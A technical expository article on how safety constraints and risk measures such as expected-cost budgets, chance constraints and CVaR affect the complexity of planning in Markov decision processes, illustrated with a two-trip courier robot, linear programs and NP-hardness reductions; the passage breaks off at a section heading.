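# How Safety Constraints and Risk Measures Change the Difficulty of Planning in Markov Decision Processes

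## The decision model, the safety requirements and the measures of difficulty

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose response is partly random. Engineers use MDPs to plan maintenance and robot routes, and they are the basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. The classical aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average, but that is often not enough. A delivery robot should be quick but also seldom crash, and a research project should reach its goals before the money runs out.

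The practical task is to take a model of the agent's environment and a safety requirement, and either produce a rule of behaviour that meets the requirement or judge whether an existing rule does. The computation required depends heavily on the form of the requirement and the kinds of rule allowed. Some combinations are easy for models with thousands of states. Others have no efficient algorithm unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, and a few have been proved to have none, whether or not the conjecture holds.

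### The model and its policies

An MDP consists of finite sets of states and actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The agent's total reward has two common definitions. With a finite horizon, the process stops after H steps and the total is the sum of the rewards. In the discounted version, the process never stops, and the total weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37.

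A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) starts from the most general kind, a history-dependent randomized policy, which maps everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each action. A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the state. Any of these policies can also be deterministic, meaning that it always picks a single action instead of choosing at random, which makes it easier to predict and audit. McMahan's example of a randomized policy is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

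### Planning for reward alone

Without a safety requirement, all this freedom turns out to be unnecessary. The reason lies in backward induction, a procedure that starts at the last step and works towards the first. With one step left, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, and the planner writes that reward down as the state's value. With two steps left, the planner scores each action by its immediate reward plus the average of the values just written down, with the transition probabilities as weights, and again keeps the best. In symbols, if V_n(s) is the best expected reward from state s with n steps to go and V_0 = 0, then

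$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big].$$

For S states, A actions and H steps, this takes on the order of H·S²·A operations. A model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps needs about a billion operations, which takes seconds. Trying every policy would be infeasible, since the same model has 10^1000 deterministic stationary policies.

As Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, the maximizing actions form an optimal policy. This policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the number of steps left. The best action in a given state may well change as the steps run out. For example, stopping to charge a battery can be worthwhile with ten steps left but is pointless with one.

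The procedure is valid for two reasons. The reward the agent can still collect depends on its current state and not on how it got there, so the agent gains nothing from memory. The average of several actions' scores also never exceeds the best of them, so it gains nothing from choosing actions at random. Under a safety budget, neither fact may hold. If a policy may cause only a limited number of accidents on average, whether a risky action is acceptable depends on the risks taken earlier and on those the policy would take in branches that this run never enters, because all of them draw on one budget. McMahan attributes the failure of a single backward pass to these cyclic dependencies between subproblems.

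The discounted version has no last step to start from, so the standard method, value iteration, starts from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly applies the same recurrence with γ in front of the future term. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey that first appeared in 1995, analyses this method. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the number of sweeps needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ). This growth occurs even in tiny models. In the survey's three-state example, the agent chooses between a penalty of 1 at every step for ever and a single penalty slightly smaller than the discounted total. With γ = 0.99, value iteration started from zero prefers the wrong option for about 458 sweeps.

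The discounted problem always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Littman and colleagues use linear programming, the optimization of a linear function under linear constraints, to show that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time for any γ. The program has one variable V(s) per state and one constraint per state and action, V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and its solution is the smallest values that satisfy all the constraints. They state it for costs, with the signs reversed. The variables of the dual program are the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and this is the form to which one can add a safety budget.

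### A courier with two trips

A delivery robot must make two trips. A slow trip earns 6 and is safe. A fast trip earns 10 and has an accident with probability 0.1, independently of the other trip. After an accident, the robot still earns the trip's pay and can still make any remaining trip. For risk measures that need one number per run, each accident subtracts 20 from the total.

Backward induction solves the unconstrained problem by choosing the fast trip both times, since 10 is more than 6. The two trips earn 20 in total, with 0.2 expected accidents. A penalty of 20 per accident does not change the choice, because a fast trip is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 on average, still more than 6. The penalty does not change the difficulty either, because it only alters the rewards and the problem remains an ordinary MDP.

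| Plan | Expected pay | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one accident | Pay minus 20 per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 for certain |
| One slow, one fast | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 16 (probability 0.9), −4 (0.1) |
| Fast, then fast again only if the first trip went well | 19.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 20 (0.81), 0 (0.09), −4 (0.1) |
| Fast, fast | 20 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 20 (0.81), 0 (0.18), −20 (0.01) |

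The cautious plan in the third row is history-dependent if the state records only which trip comes next. If the state also records whether an accident has happened, the plan is an ordinary time-dependent policy. A state with such a record added is called an augmented state. The last two plans have the same chance of at least one accident but different expected numbers of accidents, so a limit on the expected number can allow one plan and rule out the other, while a limit on the chance allows both or neither.

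### Ways to state the requirement

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) uses an everyday example to show why one might look beyond the average. Someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for the bus, even if the bus is quicker on average.

- A limit on expected cost caps the average, for instance at 0.1 accidents per pair of trips, and an MDP with one or more budgets of this kind is a constrained MDP.
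- A limit on every run allows no possible run to exceed the budget, either when it ends (an almost-sure constraint) or at any moment on the way (an anytime constraint).
- A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad outcome, for instance a 5% chance of any accident.
- A variance limit caps the spread of the total reward around its mean, or trades that spread off against the mean.
- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average total over the worst given fraction of outcomes, say the worst 10% of runs, and the planner either maximizes it or keeps it above some level.

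The almost-sure and anytime limits differ when costs can be negative. For example, a vehicle that refuels halfway may finish with its net fuel use within the limit, even though it exceeded the limit before refueling. It then meets the almost-sure limit but violates the anytime limit. In the courier example, the requirements on cost and probability can be applied directly to accidents, but variance and CVaR apply to a single total, so they are calculated from the last column of the table.

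### The measures of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the necessary time or memory grows with the length of the input in bits. The problems are usually yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a policy that earns at least 16 with at most 0.1 expected accidents?" A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time at most polynomial in the input length. A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, the question "is there a deterministic stationary policy that earns this much within that expected budget?" is in NP because the policy itself is the proof, and checking it only takes solving a system of linear equations.

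A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Almost all researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for that class and also belongs to it. For example, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for reward alone is P-complete. It is therefore one of the hardest problems in P, and extra processors most likely cannot speed it up dramatically.

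Beyond NP come three larger classes.

PP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a majority vote over random polynomial-time runs can decide, and it includes all of NP. A typical question is whether a plan succeeds with probability at least one half. A program can simulate the plan once and vote yes if it succeeds. But the true probability may exceed one half by so little that no feasible number of simulations would reveal it. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, showed that evaluating even a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete when the model is described compactly.

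PSPACE contains the problems a machine can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only signals about the state. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time. An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The same planning problem can fall into different complexity classes depending on how its input is written. Backward induction is fast relative to the number of states, but a model with thirty yes-or-no features has 2^30 states, about a billion, and its description may fit on a page. Relative to the length of that description, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete in general, and PSPACE-complete if plans may run only for a polynomial number of steps. The way the horizon is written also matters. Balaji and colleagues proved that finding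 an optimal policy is EXP-complete when the horizon is written in binary, because a few extra digits greatly lengthen the calculation. Discounting removes much of this difficulty, since rewards far in the future count for little. *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)* (Tseng, 1990) gives an algorithm that comes within any chosen error in time proportional to the logarithm of the horizon and to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

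Binary notation most often affects difficulty through budgets. A budget of one million takes only 20 bits to write down, but a planner that must know at each step how much the agent has spent has to distinguish a million levels. Haase and Kiefer describe the standard method for non-negative whole-number costs, which pairs every state with the cost so far, ignores levels above the budget, and solves the larger MDP. With 1,000 original states, there are about a billion pairs. Switching the accounts from euros to cents adds seven bits to the budget and multiplies the work by a hundred.

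An algorithm like this runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers but not in their number of digits. It often works well when budgets are modest or can be rounded to a coarse grid. A strongly NP-hard problem stays NP-hard even when all its numbers are small, so it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. This distinction matters more to a practitioner than the label "NP-hard" alone, because rounding may help when a problem is hard only because its numbers are large.

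For an NP-hard problem, the best available guarantee is usually a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), an algorithm that comes within any chosen error of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and in one over the error. Halving the error may, for example, double or quadruple the running time. With a safety requirement, it matters whether the error falls on the reward or on the safety budget. Losing 1% of the reward is harmless, but exceeding an accident budget by 1% may not be. McMahan's FPTAS for several kinds of constrained planning rounds the rewards and keeps the costs exact, so the budget holds.

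### What a worst-case result means for one instance

All these labels describe difficulty on the worst input of each size. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) lists well-known cases in which worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to practice. The simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time on contrived examples from 1972, but it routinely solves programs with millions of variables. The ellipsoid method, the first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee, is not competitive with it in practice. Interior-point methods later combined a polynomial guarantee with practical speed, so Littman, Dean and Kaelbling's complaint that the provably fast methods were too slow to use is now dated.

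Howard's policy iteration, a popular alternative to value iteration, evaluates the current policy and then switches every state at once to the action that looks best under those values. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) proves that this method can need exponentially many rounds, even when the model is deterministic and no state has more than two actions. In the models the paper constructs, the successive policies count upwards in binary, one increment at a time. This behaviour depends on a discount factor extremely close to 1. The smallest model of the main family has 363 states, and its γ differs from 1 by less than 10^−218. Policy iteration has a polynomial bound for any fixed discount factor, so the theorem settles a long-standing question about the algorithm but gives no reason to abandon it at γ = 0.99. Solving MDPs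 also remains in P, because linear programming does it in polynomial time.

An NP-hardness proof is stronger because it applies to every algorithm. As Roughgarden explains, if P ≠ NP, any algorithm for the problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some, or both. This doesn't establish which inputs cause these failures. The courier problem belongs to families that are NP-hard and worse, but it can be solved by hand because it has only six deterministic plans.

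Larger instances can be easy too. Finding the best grouping of data points is NP-hard under almost every natural definition of "best", yet simple methods do well on real data, perhaps because clustering is hard mainly when the data have no meaningful groups. Whether something similar holds for safety-constrained planning depends on the models people build, which a hardness theorem can't settle. Caution seems right because an adversary who can influence the model makes the worst case realistic, and because a heuristic that fails on a hard instance may quickly return a policy that breaks the limit, with no long running time to signal the failure.

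That makes it worth checking the finished policy separately, which is often easier than finding the policy. For a stationary policy and a limit on expected cost, the check requires solving one system of linear equations with one unknown per state. When the limit is on the probability of exceeding a cost budget, and the costs are large numbers written in binary, even the check can be PP-hard.

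## Limiting expected cost with a linear program

A limit on expected cost changes the difficulty less than any of the other requirements. The planner can add one constraint for each budget to the occupancy-measure linear program for reward alone. Solving the larger program still gives the exact optimum in polynomial time if the policy may choose actions at random, but requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* briefly describe this method and refer to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for details.

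### Counting visits

Let c_1, …, c_M be the cost functions of a constrained MDP, with budgets B_1, …, B_M. Here, each budget B_i limits the expected discounted total of c_i. The starting state follows a known distribution μ.

The unknowns of the program are the entries of the occupancy measure,

$$x(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where the indicator equals 1 if the agent takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. An agent that does so at steps 0 and 2 of every run, and at no other time, has x(s, a) = 1 + γ². The policy's expected reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), and its expected cost is the same sum with c_i in place of r.

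Not every table of non-negative numbers belongs to a policy, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. The flow equations express this, with one equation for each state s′:

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The left side counts visits to s′. The right side adds the chance of starting there to the discounted arrivals from all states.

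Many texts multiply x by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to 1. The budgets then need the same factor. The lecture notes include the factor in their definition of x but leave it out of their flow equations. Their program is correct, but at γ = 0.99, a reader who estimates x from the definition would get a cost 100 times too small to compare with the program's budget.

### The program and the policy it yields

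The planner solves

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad \sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le B_i,\quad i=1,\dots,M,$$

and turns the solution into a stationary randomized policy by taking each action in proportion to its count:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

Where the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches the state, so the program allows any action there. A robot that could reach such a state because of an error in the model needs a separate fallback.

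For a model with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the linear program has 10,000 variables and 1,000 flow equations, plus one constraint per budget. Each budget is a single number, so measuring costs in cents instead of euros adds only a few digits and no new states. For a finite horizon, the program has a separate set of variables for each step, and *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) describes this version as well known.

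The main practical limit of linear programming is problem size, which *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives as a reason to look for other methods. For continuous states, the planner has to work with a finite grid. Saldi (2018) proves in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal value on the grid converges to that of the original model as the grid becomes finer.

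### Why the program is exact

The linear program optimizes over tables of numbers, whereas the original problem allows any policy, including one that depends on the whole history. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves in two steps that the two problems have the same optimum.

The counts of any policy, including a history-dependent one, satisfy the flow equations, since these only describe where visits come from. Now suppose x satisfies the flow equations, and let π be the stationary policy read off from it. The state counts of π solve a linear system with one equation per state, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The totals Σ_a x(s, a) solve the same system, so they are the state counts of π. Because π splits each total in the proportions of x, its full table of counts is x. Every history-dependent policy therefore has a stationary counterpart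 with the same expected reward and the same expected costs. Memory doesn't help here, just as it doesn't in planning for reward alone, but randomizing can.

The flow equations are linear, so the weighted average of two solutions is another solution. The possible tables x form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. With one cost, the achievable pairs of expected cost and expected reward form a convex polygon, because both numbers are linear in x. The best policy within the budget corresponds to the highest point of this polygon that does not lie beyond the budget line. Convexity ensures that any local optimum is also the best overall.

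Without a budget, the linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy. The budget line usually crosses an edge between two corners, at a point that only a randomized policy can reach.

### One extra action per budget

The program also limits how much randomness the policy needs. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a vertex, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of rows. If the policy reaches all S states, the S flow equations and M budget rows allow at most S + M positive entries of x. Each state needs at least one positive entry, for the action taken there, which leaves at most M for additional actions across all states. Unreached states do not affect the bound, since their flow equations contain only zeros. A budget that the policy does not use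 up adds no extra action, because the unused amount counts as a positive variable.

With one budget, then, the policy needs to randomize in at most one state, and between only two actions. More generally, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that if some policy meets M constraints, there is an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, even with countably many states. For long-run averages, *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves that with M cost constraints the agent needs to randomize in at most M states. The proof assumes that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* notes that without this assumption, an optimal policy may have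 to change over time.

The simplex method returns a vertex, but an interior-point solver may return a point in the middle of a set of equally good solutions, which gives a policy that randomizes more than necessary. Most interior-point solvers offer a final step, usually called crossover, that moves to a vertex.

### The courier with a budget of 0.15 accidents

Suppose the courier may have at most 0.15 expected accidents over its two trips. Let f₁ and f₂ be the expected numbers of fast trips at the two steps, and s₁ and s₂ those of slow trips. The program is

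$$\max\ 10(f_1+f_2)+6(s_1+s_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_1+s_1=1,\quad f_2+s_2=f_1+s_1,\quad 0.1(f_1+f_2)\le 0.15.$$

The budget allows 1.5 fast trips on average. Two slow trips would earn 12 and each fast trip adds 4, so the best expected pay is 12 + 4 × 1.5 = 18. One vertex solution takes the fast route first, then takes the fast or slow route with equal probability. It has three positive variables, matching the three constraints (one for each step and one for the budget). Going fast with probability 0.75 on both trips also earns 18, but this solution has four positive variables, so it isn't a vertex.

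No deterministic plan does as well. The six plans have 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.2 expected accidents. The last two exceed the budget, and the best of the other four earns 16.4. That plan is odd because the courier goes fast first, then goes fast again only if it has just had an accident.

### Multipliers as prices

Until both trips are fast, each extra 0.1 of accident budget allows one more fast trip and adds 4 reward, a rate of 40 reward per expected accident. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint, and a linear-programming solver returns it with the solution. If the courier also had a medium speed that earned 9 with an accident probability of 0.05, the multiplier would be 60 for budgets up to 0.1 and 20 from there to 0.2, because an optimal plan first makes the changes that add the most reward per unit of accident probability. Above 0.2 the multiplier is zero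 because the courier can't use the extra budget. In general, a multiplier is zero unless its constraint binds, a rule called complementary slackness. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this rule in its analysis of the multipliers.

The prices come from the dual program, which assigns a value V(s) to each state and a price λ_i to each budget:

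$$\min_{V,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s\mu(s)V(s)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_ic_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

For fixed λ, this is an ordinary planning problem in which each cost, weighted by λ, is subtracted from the reward. Any V and λ that satisfy the constraints give an upper bound on the reward of every policy within the budgets, which helps someone judge a policy they didn't produce. In the courier example, λ = 40 makes each trip worth 6 at either speed, so the bound is 12 + 40 × 0.15 = 18, and a plan that earns 18 within the budget must be optimal. For a finite discounted model, the best bound equals the best reward achievable within the budgets whenever some policy meets them. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the two programs also agree for total costs under appropriate conditions.

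The price can be high when the budget is nearly impossible to meet. If a known policy stays below the budget by a margin δ, the price is at most the optimal reward minus that policy's reward, divided by δ. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves this and simplifies the bound to 1/δ for rewards scaled between 0 and 1. Two slow trips earn 12 and leave a margin of 0.15, so the bound is (18 − 12)/0.15 = 40, which equals the price in this example. When the margin is close to zero, a tiny error in the estimated accident rate can change the achievable reward considerably.

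### The trap at the right price

It is tempting to find the right price, charge it for every accident, and solve the resulting unconstrained problem by backward induction. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem,

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[R(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-B)\big],$$

where R and C are the policy's expected reward and cost and B is the budget. The value of this problem is correct, but the policy that comes out may not be.

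| Plan | Expected accidents | Expected pay | Pay minus 30 per accident | Pay minus 40 per accident | Pay minus 50 per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One slow, one fast | 0.1 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Fast, then fast only after an accident | 0.11 | 16.4 | 13.1 | 12 | 10.9 |
| Fast, then a coin flip | 0.15 | 18 | 13.5 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Fast, then fast only if the first trip went well | 0.19 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 12 | 10.1 |
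| Fast, fast | 0.2 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

With a penalty of 30 per accident, the courier always goes fast and exceeds the budget, just as it did with the earlier penalty of 20. With a penalty of 50, it always goes slowly and leaves some of the budget unused. At exactly 40, all plans tie. Backward induction breaks the tie arbitrarily and usually returns a deterministic plan, which either exceeds the budget or leaves part of it unused. The coin-flip plan is among the best at 40, but no penalty makes it the only best plan.

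The problem also occurs outside toy examples with a single budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can either stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal. Now suppose the planner replaces the constraints with a fixed reward for each step in a region, and gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base. If the two regions have different rewards, the agent ignores the region with the lower one. If their rewards are equal and below 1, it spends half its time at the base and too little in the regions. If they are equal and above 1, it stays in one region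 forever. The right policy is optimal only if all three rewards are 1, and then every other policy is optimal too. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, no stationary reward function can express the goals of convex MDPs, which include constrained MDPs.

The solution to the occupancy-measure program gives the action probabilities directly. A planner who has only the optimal Lagrange multiplier must still choose probabilities for the tied actions so that the expected cost exactly meets the budget. *Minimizing Age of Detection for a Markov Source over a Lossy Channel* (2025) does this by randomizing between the policies that are optimal for multipliers just above and just below the optimal one.

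When the model is too large for a linear program, the usual method alternates between improving the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. The multiplier tends to rise while the policy violates the limit and to fall otherwise (*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Agnihotri (2025) writes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that such methods often satisfy constraints poorly or oscillate. The post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* attributes the oscillation to the relative speed of the two updates. In its simulation, with one state and two actions, the action probability swings between its extremes if the policy changes quickly and the multiplier slowly, and approaches the correct value of one half if the speeds are reversed. The post supports this explanation with a heuristic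 argument and the simulation, but not a full convergence proof. According to the post, nearly all papers on learning in constrained MDPs that use two speeds update the policy faster, which is the order that oscillates.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the penalty oscillate and keep adjusting it while the agent acts. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, and the loss of reward is at most proportional to the step size of the penalty updates. On a long series of trips with a budget of 0.075 accidents per trip, the penalty would hover around 40 per accident and the courier would go fast on about three trips in four. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, so the earlier problem returns if the updates stop and the agent keeps its latest policy.

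### Where the method goes wrong

Sometimes no policy meets the budgets. With a single budget, the planner can check this by solving an ordinary MDP that minimizes the cost and comparing the minimum with the limit. With several budgets, each may be achievable alone but not all together. The courier can earn 15, and it can stay within 0.05 expected accidents, but earning 15 requires at least 0.075 expected accidents. The linear program is infeasible when the requirements conflict, and a version that minimizes the total overrun shows how far they are from being compatible. Infeasibility is less explicit with the Lagrangian. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a study of automated intrusion response, the value of the Lagrangian becomes infinite when the constraint is infeasible. In an iterative method, this means the multiplier keeps growing.

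Even an exact solution to the linear program can be unsafe if the cost leaves out some harm, because the optimal policy will cause that harm if doing so earns more reward. Discounting creates a similar problem by giving later accidents less weight. With γ = 0.99, an accident 500 steps ahead counts as less than 0.007 of an accident today, so a policy can meet a discounted budget by postponing accidents. A planner who cares about the number of accidents should use a finite horizon without discounting, or a long-run average. The cost can also have its own discount factor, but this changes the form of the optimal policy.

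A limit on expected cost can allow disastrous runs. A delivery company that limits expected accidents to 0.15 per day would accept a plan with no accidents on 999 days out of 1,000 and 150 accidents on the remaining day. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) classifies limits on expected cost as risk-neutral, unlike limits on VaR or CVaR. A stricter constraint requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* gives an algorithm for finding a near-optimal stationary policy under this constraint. A run can still contain any finite number of bad stretches, as long as its average recovers.

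The optimal policy also depends on where the process starts, which never happens when planning for reward alone. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states and a single step that counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which changes nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but lowers a second score by 1. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 on both. The second score must not be negative on average. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If 80% do, it can move with probability up to 1/4, and if 60% do, up to 2/3. The agent on the left has the same options in each case, but the runs that start on the right raise the average second score and so allow some moves. Anyone evaluating such a policy should therefore check the expected cost from each important starting state, and add a separate budget constraint for any group of runs that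 needs its own protection.

The same dependence causes errors when the agent re-plans midway. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Suppose the courier has taken its fast first trip and then plans again with a fresh budget of 0.15. One fast trip has only 0.1 expected accidents, so the new plan goes fast for certain, and the two trips together have 0.2, which exceeds the original limit. To avoid this, the planner should set the budget in each state to the original plan's expected future cost from that state. After the first trip that is 0.05, whether or not an accident has happened, because the limit applies to the average number of accidents over many runs, not the number in one run.

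All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that if the probabilities are uncertain and several budgets must hold in the worst case, finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy meets the budgets. Both problems remain NP-hard when the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, although a single worst-case objective is still easy to optimize in that case.

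## Insisting on a deterministic policy

With one budget, the policy from the linear program randomizes in at most one state, but many users want no randomness. If a warehouse robot always does the same thing in the same situation, its operators can test that situation once, and they can explain an accident without knowing the outcome of a random draw. McMahan adds that deterministic policies are easy to implement and help several agents coordinate, since each can predict what the others will do. In *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) value deterministic policies for their low computational requirements.

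Under a budget on expected cost, this preference can lower the achievable reward, as it did for the courier, and it makes planning NP-hard.

### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem is to choose items from a list so that their total value is as high as possible and their total weight stays within a limit. It is NP-hard, and it can be encoded as a very small MDP. From the start state, the agent moves to one of n item states, each with probability 1/n. In the state for item i, the agent either takes the item, for a reward of n·v_i and a cost of n·w_i, or leaves it, for no reward or cost. Then the process ends.

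The factor n cancels the probability 1/n, so a deterministic policy's expected reward is the total value of the items it takes, and its expected cost is their total weight. Finding the best deterministic policy within the budget is therefore the knapsack problem. Memory does not help, because the agent reaches each item state in only one way.

Take three items with values 60, 100 and 120, weights 10, 20 and 30, and a budget of 50.

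| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take items 1 and 2 | 160 | 30 |
| Take items 1 and 3 | 180 | 40 |
| Take items 2 and 3 | 220 | 50 |
| Take items 1 and 2, and item 3 with probability 2/3 | 240 | 50 |
| Take all three | 280 | 60 |

The best deterministic policy earns 220 and the best randomized one earns 240. The randomized problem is easy because the agent can take a fraction of an item. It sorts the items by value per unit of weight (6, 5 and 4 here), takes them in that order, and takes as much of the last one as the budget allows.

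One shortcut is to solve the linear program and then remove the one random choice. If the budget binds, the randomized policy chooses between two actions in a single state. Fixing either action gives a deterministic policy, and at least one of the two policies is within the budget. The planner can evaluate both by solving two systems of linear equations, keep the one with the higher reward among those within the budget, and compare its reward with the optimum of the linear program, which no policy within the budget can exceed. If the gap is small, the planner can accept this policy. In the example, the shortcut gives a reward of 160, which is 80 below the bound and 60 below the best deterministic policy.

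Removing the random choice from the linear program's solution can lose almost all of the reward. Suppose one item has value 2 and weight 1, another has value 100 and weight 100, and the weight budget is 100. The linear program takes the first item and 99% of the second, for a reward of 101. Without the random choice, the reward is only 2, although taking just the second item would earn 100.

The knapsack problem has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for whole-number weights. It fills in a table with one entry for each combination of item and weight up to the budget, or 150 entries in the example. This construction therefore leaves open the possibility that rounding makes deterministic planning tractable in general. A different construction rules that out when the policy must also be stationary.

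### Round trips and stationary policies

*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proves that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted MDP with constraints is NP-hard, because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is that of deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

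Suppose an agent travels by road among N towns, starting at one called the depot, and receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 each time it is there. A stationary deterministic policy always leaves a given town by the same road, so once the agent revisits a town, it repeats the same loop forever. It therefore either returns to the depot every k steps, where k is at most N, or never returns. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted number of visits to the depot is 1/(1 − γ^k) if the agent returns and 1 if it doesn't, since the start counts as a visit. Longer loops mean fewer discounted visits, so a cost budget can exclude every loop through the depot that misses a town.

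With ten towns and γ = 0.99, a round trip through all ten gives 10.46 discounted visits to the starting town. A round trip through nine gives 11.56, and shorter trips give more. Under a budget of 11, a stationary deterministic policy can earn 10.46 if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, and only 1 if it doesn't. Finding the best such policy would therefore determine whether the cycle exists.

The gap stays wide in larger networks if the discount factor is set to 1 − 1/N². A full round trip then earns about N, and the next shorter one earns about 1 more, so a budget between them needs only a few digits. The problem is therefore strongly NP-hard when the discount factor is part of the input, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the best reward that a stationary deterministic policy can earn within the budget.

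The hardness in this construction comes from not letting the policy depend on the time step. Suppose that all roads run through a hub, so the ten towns have no Hamiltonian cycle. A stationary deterministic policy either shuttles between the depot and the hub, which gives 50.25 visits and exceeds the budget of 11, or never returns to the depot and earns 1. A deterministic policy that counts its steps can shuttle until it has been at the depot 12 times and then stay away, which earns 10.77 within the budget.

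Feinberg also covers objectives that are sums of several discounted total rewards, each with its own discount factor. With constraints, finding the best stationary policy for such an objective is NP-hard even if the policy may randomize.

### Limited equipment and guaranteed arrival

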